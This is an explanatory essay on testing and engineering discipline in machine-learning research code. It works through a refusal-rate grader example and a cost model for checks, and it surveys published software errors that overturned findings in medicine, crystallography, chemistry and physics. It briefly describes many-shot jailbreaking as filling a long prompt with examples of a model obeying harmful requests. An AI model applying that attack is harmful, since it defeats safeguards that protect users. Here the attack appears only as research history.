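# Software engineering discipline and speed in machine learning research code

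## What research code is and what engineering discipline adds

Research code is code written to produce or check a finding. The finding is the product, and the code may never run again. In machine learning, nearly every finding comes from such code because the whole experiment is software. Scripts train a model or send it questions, score its outputs and draw the figures.

Engineering discipline means testing code automatically, reviewing colleagues' changes, keeping the code well structured and repairing it as it ages. Professional programmers developed these habits around code that many people maintain for years. Each practice takes time that a researcher could use for another experiment, but skipping them makes it more likely that an unnoticed mistake will make a published result false.

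### How research code differs from product code

Benureau and Rougier (2017) argue in *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* that scientific code differs from production software in purpose, because it tests a hypothesis rather than providing a service. The two therefore need different standards of success, even when they look the same.

In *Writing Code for (Machine Learning) Research*, Pu (2021) points out that business code runs for years and may serve billions of people, whereas research code runs mostly for its author and may be obsolete within days. Pu concludes that tests are a waste of time because they double the effort of adding a feature that may be dropped within a week. He adds that bugs need not matter much, because research code has a narrow scope. This last argument is weak, because a narrow scope makes a bug harmless only if it affects inputs the study never uses,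 and a bug can also affect the inputs behind the headline number.

Adam Shostack also starts from the fact that research code changes rapidly, but he thinks this makes tests necessary, whereas Pu thinks it makes them obsolete. In *Code*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog about scientific models of the pandemic, he accepts that exploratory code may reasonably do different things from one day to the next, and he forgives scientists a good deal of missing documentation. He calls missing automated tests the least excusable lapse, because programmers easily fail to see what a change in one place does elsewhere. Much depends on which code is changing, since an experiment may last two days while the function that scores its output is reused in the next ten experiments.

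Exploratory code here means research code that a researcher writes to learn quickly whether an idea is worth pursuing, and expects to throw away. Some researchers therefore work in two separate modes, a quick one for trying ideas and a slower one for results that others will rely on.

### A script that reports a refusal rate

Safety researchers want to know how often language models refuse requests. A small script can measure this by sending 1,000 prompts to a model, having a grader mark whether each reply is a refusal, and printing the share of refusals. A grader is a program or model that scores an AI system's output. Here, it only searches for two phrases.

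```python
def is_refusal(reply):                    # the grader
    return "I can't" in reply or "I cannot" in reply

prompts = read_lines("prompts.txt")       # 1,000 requests
replies = [ask_model(p) for p in prompts]
labels = [is_refusal(r) for r in replies]
print(sum(labels) / len(labels))          # the refusal rate
```

Even a script of this size gives each of the basic practices something to do.

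| Term | Meaning | In the refusal-rate script |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | An automatic check that one small piece of code gives the right output for a chosen input | Give the grader "I cannot help with that" and check that it returns True |
| Regression test | An automatic check that a change to the code has not altered behaviour that should stay the same | Speed up the grader, run it on saved replies and check that the labels match the old ones |
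| Golden output | A stored output from a trusted run, which serves as the standard for later runs | A file holding the 1,000 labels from a run that the author trusts |
| Code review | The reading of code by someone other than its author, before the code joins the shared version or anyone relies on its results | A colleague reads the grader and asks what happens to an empty reply |
| Refactoring | Changing the structure of code without changing what it computes | Move the refusal phrases into one named list; the reported rate stays the same |
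| Technical debt | The extra future work that shortcuts in today's code cause | Copy the script for each of five models, so that a later fix to the grader has to go into five files |

Benureau and Rougier include a small golden output in their example program, which takes ten random steps up or down. The program sets the random number generator's starting point (the seed) to 42 and compares the resulting walk with ten stored positions. A mismatch warns the user that something, perhaps a new version of the programming language, has changed the program's behaviour, but Benureau and Rougier note that passing the test "does not guarantee anything".

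Barnes (2026) writes in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* that unit tests confirm what a program does on the chosen inputs, and that developers often wrongly assume the same tests would fail if the code were wrong. Developers can check this by deliberately breaking the code, for instance by changing a "less than" to a "greater than", and seeing whether any test fails.

### Running, reproducible and correct

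Code that runs, code that gives the same result again and code that is correct are three different things. Benureau and Rougier's random walk example shows that code with the first two properties can still fail or give a different result under another version of Python. Their first version ran under Python 2 but failed under Python 3. A later version ran under both and used a fixed seed, so it printed the same walk every time on a given machine. But it printed a different walk under Python 3.3 than under Python 3.2, because Python's developers had changed the random number generator. Benureau and Rougier fixed this by using a more stable function and storing the seed, the code version and the Python version with the result.

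None of this shows whether the result is right. With its seed set to 439, the script took ten steps upward in a row. Anyone could repeat that run exactly, but someone who judged random walks by it would badly misunderstand them.

The refusal-rate script can fail silently in the same way. Suppose the model refuses 400 of the 1,000 prompts, but in 150 of those replies it types "I can’t" with a curly apostrophe, while the grader looks for a straight one. The script reports 25% instead of 40%. If its author publishes the code with the saved replies and every library version, anyone who reruns it will also get 25%. This confirms how the published number was produced but doesn't reveal the error.

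The statistician Roger Peng concluded more generally, in *Treading a New Path for Reproducible Research* (2013), that readers can learn practically nothing about an analysis's validity from the fact that it is reproducible. Leek and Peng, in *Reproducible research can still be wrong* (2015), therefore list a correct analysis as a separate requirement, alongside available data and code. Reproducibility does help outsiders find errors, and a reader who opened the saved replies would probably spot the apostrophes within minutes. But they can do so only after publication, when Peng thinks correcting anything takes the most resources.

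Terms for repeating research vary between fields. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for consistent results across studies that each gather their own data. Economists mostly say "replicate" for both, according to *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018). Benureau and Rougier use "replication" to mean writing new code from an article's description and getting the same results. "Independent reimplementation" is a clearer name for writing that new code without copying the original and comparing the results.

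Consistent results can also mislead when the code is written by a coding agent, a language model that edits and runs code on its own. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran each of four agents five times on 50 bug-fixing tasks. On 19 of the tasks, GPT-5 submitted a fix in all five runs and every fix failed. The five failed fixes for a task resembled one another far more than fixes for unrelated tasks did, so the agent seems to have misread the problem the same way each time. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, and its failure rate is a poor guide to theirs. Whatever the rate, five matching answers do not amount to five separate confirmations, because an agent can repeat the same mistake. Mehta judged the fixes by each project's tests, however, so a faulty test would have marked a sound fix as a failure.

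### The oracle problem

A test consists of an input, a program, an output and an oracle, the standard name for whatever decides whether the output is right. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates the oracle with a function that recognises leap years. Given 1900, the function should return false, because century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400. The tester can look up this rule, so the oracle is easy to obtain.

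In "On Testing Non-Testable Programs" (1982), Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, meaning no way to check whether its output is correct, or if working out the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. Her plainest example is a program that people write because they don't already know the answer. The difficulty of testing such programs is now called the oracle problem, and research code runs into it constantly. For example, researchers write a script to measure a new model's refusal rate because they can't look up the true rate, so they have no known value to check the script's output against.

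*Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018) reviewed 62 studies, all from before 2013, and found the oracle problem throughout. Some programs compute answers that were previously unknown. Others rest on uncertain models that allow no single correct output, or start without clear requirements because the work is exploratory. Rounding in long numerical calculations makes it hard to decide how close an output must be to count as correct. Scientists also tend to see the code and the theory in it as one thing, and they run the code to judge the theory. The review cites reports of scientists who thought they had to revise their physics and later found small faults in the program. A safety researcher who sees 25% may likewise start explaining why the model complies so readily.

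Testers have found ways to work without a full oracle, and most of them apply to the script:

- A person can supply the right answers for a small part of the job. Someone who reads 50 random replies should count about 20 refusals, against 12 or 13 from the grader.
- An invariance test checks that a change to the input which should not matter leaves the output unchanged. Replacing every curly apostrophe in the saved replies with a straight one should not move the refusal rate. Here the rate jumps from 25% to 40%, and the test exposes the bug although nobody knows the right rate. Invariance tests are one form of metamorphic test, which compares two runs whose results ought to stand in a known relation.
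- A second grader, which a colleague writes from the description alone, will disagree with the first on 150 replies if it handles both apostrophes.
- A reference result is a published or independently obtained result that new code should reproduce before anyone trusts it. The author could first run the script on a model whose refusal rate others have measured with the same prompts.

These checks differ in what justifies their verdicts. Mughal and Bilal propose asking what one would cite to defend an oracle's verdict. If the answer is the code's present behaviour, the oracle can catch later changes but not existing bugs. Golden outputs share this limit. Stored labels from the faulty grader would preserve the 25%, and when somebody fixed the apostrophe bug, the regression test would fail and make the fix look like the fault. Mughal and Bilal say that their ordering of oracles is a conceptual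 claim and that they did not measure error rates. The ordering still gives a reason for care when one language model writes both the code and its tests, because the same misreading of the task can end up in both.

### Why silent errors matter more than crashes

A silent error lets a program finish with a plausible but wrong result. Suppose the apostrophe bug is fixed, but the model's server fails to answer 200 of the 1,000 requests. If the script stops with an error message, the author loses an hour. If a helper function instead catches each failure and returns an empty reply, the grader finds no refusal phrase in it and counts it as compliance. The script then exits normally and reports a refusal rate of 32% when the true rate is 40%.

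AI agents that reviewed statistical analyses for *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) flagged faults that human reviewers had not raised. One analysis set the yearly cycle of its market data to 365 observations. Markets open on about 252 days a year, so the program ran without an error but looked for a yearly pattern over nearly a year and a half.

When a product gives a wrong output, it often reaches someone who notices and objects. A research script may have only one user, who has no independent idea of what the answer should be and may be hoping for a particular one. An unnoticed error does more harm as further experiments, papers and grants build on the result. *Internal replication of computational workflows in scientific research* mentions a landmark social science study that was retracted for a coding error after its lead investigator had received millions of dollars, largely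 on the strength of the erroneous findings.

Coding agents have sped up writing working code more than they have sped up checking that it is right. In *PRBench* (2026), a test of agents on reproducing physics papers, the agents typically accepted a wrong output as valid when no error message appeared. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes this kind of fault, code that is valid and plausible but wrong in meaning, as the most dangerous category of failure in scientific software. Barnes, an astronomer writing from his own practice and without measurements, reports that an agent can produce thousands of working lines in minutes, which a person may then need days or weeks to validate. When Pu complained in 2021 that tests double the work, that included the effort of writing them. An agent can now write the tests,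 and most of the remaining effort goes into checking that the code and its tests are right.

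## The case for speed, the case for discipline, and a cost model

Most advice on how carefully to write research code comes from experienced researchers describing their own habits. It is good evidence of what productive people do, but weak evidence that the habits made them productive, because none of them compared projects that followed the advice with similar projects that didn't. The reasons they give are more useful than their recommendations, because a reader can check whether a reason applies to another project.

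### The case for speed

Ethan Perez, who supervises safety research at Anthropic, has published rough weights for the criteria that his strong collaborators tend to meet. In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Hughes and Perez give "getting ideas to work quickly" a weight of 70%, with 45 points for implementation speed and 25 for the ability to get things to work. Choosing the project's direction gets 20%. Perez says the weights apply only to highly experimental work on language models and vary with a person's role.

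His reason is that nobody knows at the start which of many sensible ideas will work, and the first that does may be the fifth or the twentieth. He therefore starts with the version that needs the least code. Sending a model 10 to 100 messages in a chat window may show whether it behaves as expected. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on chosen examples, comes later. Reinforcement learning, which trains it by reward, comes last because it takes longer and needs more complicated code. Starting in a chat window also leaves fewer places for bugs, because there is no grader that could contain mistakes.

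Perez wants collaborators to favour speed heavily, but to stop and improve poor code or tooling when they notice it is slowing the project significantly. This exception doesn't cover silent errors, such as the script that reports a 25% refusal rate instead of 40%, because they don't slow the project down.

John Hughes, an independent researcher who works with Perez, wrote most of their joint guide, which describes two ways of working. In de-risk mode, a researcher answers an urgent question in a Python notebook, a document that shows code alongside its output and lets the user run each block separately. Collaborators discuss what to try next instead of thoroughly reviewing one another's code. In extended project mode, they move the code into structured scripts and add tests, code review and automatic checks.

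Projects usually start in de-risk mode. They switch to extended project mode once the idea looks feasible and the work begins to need a lot of compute or several collaborators, because a bug can then force costly reruns. Some projects start in that mode because they need substantial infrastructure from the beginning.

Hughes and Perez add that researchers often catch bugs when they move code out of notebooks. A notebook keeps every variable in memory, so running cells out of order can leave old values behind. Suppose the researcher who wrote the refusal-rate script works in a notebook, edits the prompt file and reruns only the cells that load the prompts and count the refusals. The notebook then prints a rate that appears to be for the new prompts but is calculated from replies to the old ones. A script that runs from top to bottom would collect new replies.

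Perez spends about 75% of his work in de-risk mode. Many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of a model obeying harmful requests, began as a notebook of about 50 lines. Anthropic's Alignment Science team also does most of its initial experiments this way. A mentor in interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, replied to the guide that projects in that field often stay in de-risk mode for almost their entire length. These examples show that quick notebooks can lead to successful research, but they can't include good ideas that researchers dropped because of a notebook bug.

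### The case for discipline

Gardner, Neumann and Grus (2018) similarly distinguish prototypes from reusable components in *Writing Code for NLP Research*, a conference tutorial on natural language processing. For a prototype, they recommend copying existing code and refactoring later if the idea proves useful. They call testing experimental behaviour a waste of time, much as Pu does, but they still ask for "minimal testing (but not no testing)" because some parts of a prototype aren't experimental. For instance, a file reader should return the right words and labels for two known sentences. They run such tests on tiny data sets so that each attempt to fix a bug takes seconds. For reusable components, they advise testing everything.

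Hughes and Perez decide how much engineering discipline code needs mainly by the stage of the project, whereas Gardner and colleagues also consider the particular piece of code. Gardner and colleagues' approach suits the refusal-rate script better, because its grader will stay in use after any one set of prompts is replaced and should have a test on the first day.

*Best Practices for Scientific Computing* (2012) made a much stronger claim for discipline. It cited research suggesting that productivity gains "almost immediately" offset the time such practices take. Its lead author, Greg Wilson, later helped write a more modest list, *Good enough practices in scientific computing* (Wilson, Bryan and colleagues, 2017), for researchers who work alone or with a few collaborators on projects lasting from days to months. The list leaves out unit tests, code review and continuous integration, which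 runs the tests automatically after every change.

Wilson and colleagues left out unit tests and some other practices partly because their list covers only what many researchers adopt and still use months later. They found that people doing exploratory work alone usually aren't persuaded to write unit tests. The omission is therefore little evidence about whether tests catch errors. The list does include a small example data set with a known correct output, so that anyone can check the code after a supposedly harmless change. Wilson and colleagues also note that many experienced programmers use the omitted practices even on small projects, because they have already spent the time to learn them.

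Researchers also disagree about when to write code carefully. In *Ten principles for reliable, efficient, and adaptable coding in psychology and cognitive neuroscience*, Roth, Duan and colleagues (2025) accept quick prototyping for code that nobody will use again. But they urge researchers to alternate between prototyping and careful development throughout a project, because correcting a mistake just before publication may take too much work.

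All of these researchers accept rough code for a throwaway experiment and want more care with code that others will use. They disagree about which code counts as throwaway and when its author should re-examine it.

### A cost model for checks

A check is worth doing if it saves more hours on average than it costs. A check that costs c hours therefore pays if

s × p × d × L > c

The table defines each term and works through two cases, a first probe of an idea and the main result of a paper.

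| Term | Meaning | First probe | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Chance that someone builds on the result | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| p | Chance that the code contains a serious silent error | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| d | Share of such errors that the check catches | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L | Hours lost if the error survives | 100 | 300 |
| s × p × d × L | Average hours that the check saves | 1 | 27 |
| c | Hours that the check costs | 4 | 4 |

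The inputs are illustrative, and the formula treats the probabilities as independent. There is a 2% chance (0.1 × 0.2) that the first probe contains a serious error and someone builds on the result. The check prevents half of those losses, each worth 100 hours, so it saves one hour on average but takes four hours. The same check on the main result saves 27 hours.

A shorter check may still be worthwhile for the probe, even in de-risk mode. Reading 50 replies might take 20 minutes and catch 30% of serious errors, which would save 36 minutes on average.

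The main result may justify several checks. If each check catches half of the remaining errors, the second saves 13.5 hours, the third 6.75, and the fourth about 3.4, which is less time than the check takes. Later checks will catch a smaller share if reviewers misunderstand the experiment in the same way, because they will miss the same bugs.

Researchers can also use the model to decide when to switch from speed to discipline. Once a probe succeeds and the researcher decides to build on it, s may jump from 0.1 to 0.9. Even if L is still 100 hours, the four-hour check now saves 9 hours. For the main result, waiting reduces the benefit, because a check can prevent only losses that haven't happened yet. If the researcher has already spent 200 of the 300 hours, the saving falls from 27 hours to 9. This supports Roth and colleagues' advice to work carefully throughout a project. Refactoring needs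 its own break-even rule, because its benefit depends on how often someone will change the code again.

### When a bug kills a good idea

The formula counts only losses from building on a wrong result. But a bug can also make a good idea look useless, so nobody builds on it. The formula then gives the check no value, although the loss may be large.

In a comment on *Error detection bias in research*, an online essay by the pseudonymous researcher neq1, a language-processing researcher describes how a bug can shrink a large improvement to a small one. Whoever ran the experiment then concludes that the idea was never very good and doesn't look for the bug.

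A second term can represent this loss. Let g be the chance that the idea is good, h the chance that a bug hides a good idea, and V the hours that the idea is worth. The check then pays if

d × (s × p × L + g × h × V) > c

If g and h are both 0.1, the four-hour check on the first probe breaks even when V is 600 hours, or 15 working weeks.

Whether an idea is worth that much depends on how easily another can replace it. Perez thinks there is almost always another interesting direction to try, especially with the newest models. If he's right, a researcher who wrongly drops one idea loses little more than the time already spent on it. A researcher with one well-supported hypothesis and no obvious alternative has more to lose, and should check the code before accepting a negative result.

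### When readers bear the loss

Hughes and Perez justify code review partly on the grounds that a bug may force a team to rerun days or weeks of results. Once the team publishes its results or code, a bug can waste other people's time too. *Notes on fiber length measurements* describes how one wrong assumption in a fairly simple piece of neuroscience software affected the results of another group that used it, although the group's fundamental conclusions still held.

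If ten other groups would each lose 100 hours by building on the faulty main result, L rises from 300 to 1,300 hours, and the average saving from the check rises from 27 to 117 hours. The four-hour check saves more time than it takes in either case. But a 40-hour independent reimplementation that catches the same share of errors does so only if the calculation includes the other groups' hours.

Authors who count only their own time will therefore skip some time-consuming checks that would benefit the field. Wilson and colleagues think heads of research groups can do the most about this locally, by requiring good computing practices and allowing time for them.

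### When nobody knows how common errors are

The value of p is mostly guesswork. Soergel (2015), in *Rampant software errors may undermine scientific results*, estimated it by multiplying five quantities:

- the number of lines of code
- the share of those lines that run
- the errors per line
- the chance that an error meaningfully changes the result
- the chance that the wrong result looks plausible

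Soergel estimated a 5% chance of a wrong output for a rigorous analysis of 1,000 lines. For a typical bioinformatics analysis of 100,000 lines, he expected two damaging errors per run and called a wrong output effectively certain. That slightly overstates his result, because if errors occur independently, an average of two per run leaves about a 14% chance of none. He calls the inputs to both estimates "rank speculation".

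Counts of actual mistakes don't settle the matter either. *Error detection bias in research* guesses that at least 20% of published studies include results affected by a coding error. *The reliability of replications*, a study of teams that tried to reproduce a published analysis, found 29 unintended mistakes among 24 teams. Nearly all were coding errors, such as using 1996 data instead of 2006 data. These counts show that skilled people often make such mistakes, but not how likely a serious one is to survive in a particular program.

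Many decisions don't need an exact value for p, however. With the other inputs unchanged, the four-hour check is worthwhile on the main result if p is above about 3%, but on the first probe only if p is above 80%. Any guess between those values leads to checking the main result and skipping the check on the first probe. Uncertainty about p matters more for a follow-up experiment with s at 0.5 and L at 100 hours. The threshold is then 16%, so researchers who guess 5% and 30% will reach opposite decisions.

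A wrong guess about d can do just as much harm, because any time spent on a check is wasted if d is zero. *Error Injection in Task-Based Image Quality Pipelines* tested ordinary reproducibility measures, including stored expected outputs, on code that assesses medical images. These measures detected none of six defects that were present from the start, although the defects produced errors of up to 90% in the reported score.

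### Errors that confirm expectations

The share of errors that a check catches also depends on how hard someone looks, and researchers tend to look hardest when a result surprises them. In *Error detection bias in research*, neq1 reports repeatedly getting an unexpected result, rechecking the code and sometimes finding a mistake. Researchers check expected results more casually, so errors that confirm expectations are more likely to survive.

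The essay imagines a study in which researchers expect a relative risk of about 1.5, meaning that exposed people fall ill 1.5 times as often as unexposed people. They would accept anything between 0.9 and 2.0 without much suspicion. They will search for a bug that moves the estimate from 1.5 to 3, but probably not for one that moves it to 1.2. The most damaging bug turns a true relative risk of 3 into 1.5, because the researchers then see the number they expected and miss a discovery.

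A made-up example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 100 studies each contain an error, and half of the errors produce surprising results. If researchers find 80% of the errors behind surprising results but only 20% of the others, they miss 10 of the first kind and 40 of the second. Four-fifths of the errors they miss then produce results that match what they already believed.

The essay gives an argument but no measurements. One commenter objects that wrong answers far outnumber right ones, so a faulty program should rarely produce a result close to what its author expects. That objection is convincing for a calculation with one precise answer, but less so for much research code because, as Soergel notes, nearly every output of published scientific code may look plausible. For example, few people would question a refusal rate of either 25% or 40%.

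One of Perez's criteria could make the problem worse. He says that when strong collaborators try to make a number go up, it goes up. Someone who debugs until the number rises and then stops will remove the bugs that lowered it and keep those that raised it. Perez also tells researchers to treat every experiment as a win if they learn from it, which should reduce the temptation to stop there.

Some physicists avoid the problem with blind analysis, in which they modify the data so that they don't know their results until they have mostly finished (Stanford News, 2015). A particle physicist who replied to neq1 had used a program that added the same unknown random number to every result. The physicist could see when a change to the code moved the answer, but not whether the answer agreed with theory, so expectations couldn't influence the search for errors. A review committee had to give permission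 before the physicist removed the random number. A question at the thesis defence later led the physicist to a sign error that had gone unnoticed during the blind analysis, though it changed the final result only slightly.

Blinding an analysis can be very simple. In PsyPost's *Blind analysis could reduce bias in social science biology research*, the physicist Saul Perlmutter suggests asking a colleague to randomise the labels on the experimental groups. To compare refusal rates, the colleague could rename the two models A and B, and the researcher would finish debugging the grader before learning which model refused more often.

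### What coding agents change

When agents write the tests, c falls, but the time a researcher needs to judge those tests may not. Suppose writing takes three of the four hours and working out the correct outputs takes one. If an agent does the writing in minutes, c falls to about one hour, the same as the average saving on the first probe, so testing becomes worthwhile for probes that matter slightly more than that one. Agents may also reduce L by rewriting and rerunning failed experiments with less human effort, although the computing still costs money.

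A researcher who also skips the hour of judgement reduces c almost to zero, but d may fall to zero as well. The tests can even do harm, because people who see them pass may be more willing to build on the result, which raises s while the error remains.

Roth and colleagues advise researchers to understand generated code fully before accepting it. They worry most about beginners, who may lack the experience to notice a conceptual mistake that doesn't cause a crash. They find AI assistants most useful when the researcher already knows what the code should do and can test whether it does. Models have improved since Roth and colleagues published this advice in April 2025, but someone still has to decide what the experiment should measure, including, for example, whether an empty reply counts as compliance.

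## Case reports of software errors that overturned findings outside machine learning

Retraction notices and corrections are useful evidence about silent errors because they often identify the faulty step in the code and give the results before and after the fix. There are well-documented cases in medicine, structural biology, chemistry, physics, economics and brain imaging. Some of these errors reversed a finding, while others changed the results less than is commonly believed.

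### Wrong labels in two medical studies

In November 2018, JAMA published a trial of a hospital programme designed to help patients manage chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) after a hospital stay. NEJM Journal Watch summarised the trial as finding that patients in the programme had significantly fewer COPD-related admissions and emergency visits over six months than patients who received usual care, and a better quality of life. The corrected analysis showed harm instead, with patients in the programme averaging 1.4 admissions or emergency visits, against 0.7 under usual care.

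The original data recorded the two groups as 1 and 2, and a program recoded them as 0 and 1 the wrong way round. FlowingData's *Study retracted after finding a mistaken recoding of the data* quotes the authors' explanation that their analyst ran some test programs. Their output showed only a variable called "arm", without the group names. A regression with swapped groups runs normally and gives an effect of the same size in the opposite direction, so the tests could not have exposed the mistake. A small table of old codes, new codes and group names would have exposed it within minutes.

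The authors found the error themselves, and JAMA retracted the paper and published a corrected version in October 2019, 11 months after the original. Saul Perlmutter suggests blinding an analysis by relabelling the groups, but this adds another recoding step of this kind. Whoever restores the real names should check them against the original list.

A faulty label also led to the retraction of a 2016 cancer study by Katherine Henson, Sarah Darby and colleagues. They compared randomised trials of radiotherapy for breast cancer with records from SEER, a cancer registry. Doctors chose the treatments in the registry, so women who received radiotherapy may already have been more ill. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing women with similar recorded characteristics. SEER held additional characteristics for women registered from 1990 onward, but one line of code set these to "unknown"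 for most of the women.

The largest change was for women who had a mastectomy after their cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The paper reported that their breast cancer death rate was 32% higher with radiotherapy than without it, but the corrected rate was 11% lower. Retraction Watch's *Error in one line of code sinks cancer study* reprints the notice, which gives 95% confidence intervals of 1.28 to 1.36 for the original ratio of death rates and 0.86 to 0.93 for the corrected ratio. These intervals account for chance variation between patients but not for coding errors, so the wrong result looked as precise as the corrected one.

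The team found the error within the year, while analysing the same data further. Darby asked the journal whether it wanted a correction or a retraction, and it chose the latter. The paper's general conclusion still held, because the corrected registry results differed from the trials in important ways. For example, women with one to three affected lymph nodes still had higher breast cancer mortality with radiotherapy in the registry, but not in the trials. Counting the "unknown" values by year would probably have revealed the faulty line, since variables that became available in 1990 shouldn't be missing for most women registered afterwards.

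### A sign error behind five papers

Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published five papers on the structures of MsbA and EmrE, two bacterial proteins that carry substances across the cell membrane. Researchers wanted these structures because transporter proteins help bacteria and cancers resist drugs. Gawrylewski reports in *Retractions unsettle structural bio* that other papers had cited the five 729 times when the retractions began.

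Crystallographers work out a protein's structure by passing X-rays through a crystal and measuring the pattern of spots that the scattered rays produce. The spots come in pairs. If the crystal contains heavy atoms, the two spots in a pair differ slightly in strength, and the sign of the difference helps distinguish the structure from its mirror image. Chang's group processed its measurements with an in-house program. Ma and Chang explain in one of the retraction notices that this program swapped the two members of each pair. Later steps required |F+| − |F−|, where |F+| and |F−| are the strengths of the paired spots, but the program supplied |F−| − |F+|.

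The later steps hid the mistake. Software that locates the heavy atoms finds two mirror-image solutions that fit the data equally well. Researchers can normally reject the wrong one because it leads to a meaningless map of the protein. With the signs reversed, the wrong solution gives the readable map. In *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, Jeffrey (2009) reversed the signs in data from two other proteins and ran standard programs on the data. The usual quality statistics were almost identical for the right and wrong signs. Protein helices turn in a known direction, so an expert could have recognised the mirror image in a sharp map, but Chang's first map of MsbA was too coarse to show this clearly.

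The group then fitted a normal protein model into the mirrored map, which put nearly every atom in the wrong place. This produced a high free R factor, a measure of how badly a model predicts data researchers set aside during fitting. Chang and his co-author attributed the poor fit to disorder in the crystal. They fitted 16 copies of the model at once, which lowered the free R factor by about seven percentage points. Jeffrey concludes that getting this number into the publishable range seems to have mattered more than checking the model against the map.

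Other evidence conflicted with the structures early on. Korkhov and Tate (2009) note in *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE* that a 2003 electron microscopy structure of EmrE was completely different from both of Chang's later ones. Christopher Higgins, who studied related transporters, told Gawrylewski that his group knew the 2001 structure was wrong but couldn't prove why. In September 2006, five years after the first paper, Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published a detailed structure of a related protein that made the error clear. Chang traced the fault to his software and retracted three papers that December and the other two in 2007.

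His group could have run one set of measurements through both its own program and a standard one and compared the signs. Jeffrey recommends widely used and well-tested software for this reason. Reusing the in-house program carried the same error into every paper, and the earlier structures influenced how the group interpreted its later maps. The five papers used separate measurements, but they therefore gave much less independent support than they appeared to.

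### Chemistry scripts that depended on the operating system

In 2014, Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published Python scripts that help chemists identify molecules. The scripts process calculated values for nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a technique whose signals depend on how a molecule's atoms are arranged. Chemists compare the calculated signals for each possible structure with the signals they measured.

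Five years later, a graduate student named Yuheng Luo used the scripts to verify earlier results from Philip Williams's group at the University of Hawaiʻi and got different numbers. According to Vice's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors*, the researchers then ran the code on their own computers and found that the answer varied with the operating system. The scripts relied on the computer listing their input files in a particular order, but operating systems order files differently. Bhandari Neupane and colleagues (2019) reported the problem in *Characterization of Leptazolines A-D, Polar Oxazolines from the Cyanobacterium Leptolyngbya sp*.

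The refusal-rate script could easily have the same fault if it saved each reply in a separate file and a later script matched the first file it found with the first prompt.

```python
files = glob("replies/*.txt")          # order may vary between computers
files = sorted(glob("replies/*.txt"))  # same order on every computer
```

If the files arrive in the wrong order, the overall refusal rate stays correct, because order doesn't affect a total. But the refusal rates for separate topics, such as weapons and medicine, may be wrong, because some replies count towards the wrong topic. Sorting the files makes the result consistent but not necessarily correct, since alphabetical sorting puts `reply_10` before `reply_2`. Saving the prompt's identifier with each reply is safer.

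An invariance test could have found the chemistry bug on a single computer. The test would shuffle the list of input files and check that the calculated signals stayed the same.

The amount of damage is unclear. Vice counted 158 studies that cited the 2014 paper, but some of them never used the scripts. One chemist who had cited the paper told Vice that his group had not used them. Authors rarely report their operating system, so readers usually can't tell from a publication whether the bug affected it. The tool was widely cited and unreliable, but Vice identifies no published structure that turned out to be wrong.

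### The dispute over supercooled water

Very pure water can stay liquid far below 0 °C. Some physicists think this supercooled water can exist as two liquids, one denser than the other. Real water freezes almost instantly at the relevant temperatures, so researchers often study simulations instead. In 2009, Pablo Debenedetti's group at Princeton reported signs of two liquids in ST2, a standard computer model of water. Limmer and Chandler, at Berkeley, simulated the same model and found only one liquid. In *The putative liquid-liquid transition is a liquid-solid transition in atomistic models* (2011), they argued that the supposed second liquid was ice that hadn't finished forming.

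Both groups used Monte Carlo simulation, which proposes random arrangements of the molecules and accepts or rejects each one by a rule. Limmer and Chandler generated their proposals with short simulations of moving molecules. Their code set the starting velocities by picking pairs of molecules and swapping the velocities of their atoms. Physics Today's *The war over supercooled water* (2018) explains that this made the molecules behave as if they were tens of degrees hotter than the set temperature. At the higher temperature, ST2 has only one liquid. When the Princeton group replaced the swap with a standard procedure, the Berkeley code also produced two liquids.

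A simple check would have been to compare the temperature implied by the molecules' motion with the chosen temperature. The molecules' rotation and their movement through space also implied two different temperatures, which shouldn't happen at equilibrium. The conference abstract *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition Is a Liquid-Liquid Transition in Some Atomistic Models* (2018) reports that three consistency checks easily detect the flaw. An earlier clue came from Palmer, Debenedetti and colleagues (2014), who reported that the Berkeley estimates of ice's melting temperature were about 40 degrees too low. A simulation that runs hotter than its set temperature would underestimate the melting temperature, because the ice would melt at a lower setting.

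The Princeton group suspected a bug but couldn't inspect Berkeley's code. It had repeated its own calculations with half a dozen methods, which strengthened its result but didn't explain Berkeley's. It asked for the code in late 2013 and received no clear answer for more than two years. Limmer told Physics Today that he was willing to share the code but lacked the time and staff to make it usable for outsiders.

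In 2016, Chandler wrote in Nature that the scripts were freely available on request. The Princeton group asked again, appealed to the journal's editors and finally received a working version. Jeremy Palmer, who led the search, took about a week to find three or four suspicious places in the code, and the team spent a few months testing them. He says nobody could have reconstructed the algorithm from the published paper. Releasing the code without cleaning it up might have saved both groups years of argument.

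Palmer, Haji-Akbari and colleagues published the diagnosis in *Comment on "The putative liquid-liquid transition is a liquid-solid transition"* (2018), seven years after the dispute began and a year after Chandler died. Limmer maintains that an unconventional choice of velocities isn't necessarily wrong, but his reply didn't pass peer review, and other groups have supported Princeton's calculations.

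In *Advances in Computational Studies of the Liquid-Liquid Transition in Water*, written with Poole and other colleagues, Debenedetti and Palmer themselves call the flaw a conceptual error. The description fits because the code swapped velocities as intended. A unit test that checked only for a correct swap would have passed, so catching the flaw required a test of whether the simulation obeyed the physics. The correction settles how ST2 behaves, but only experiments can show whether real water forms two liquids.

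### Two bugs that get too much of the blame

*Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported that advanced economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year when public debt exceeded 90% of national income. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the paper to support policy changes. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, later found a formula in the spreadsheet that averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

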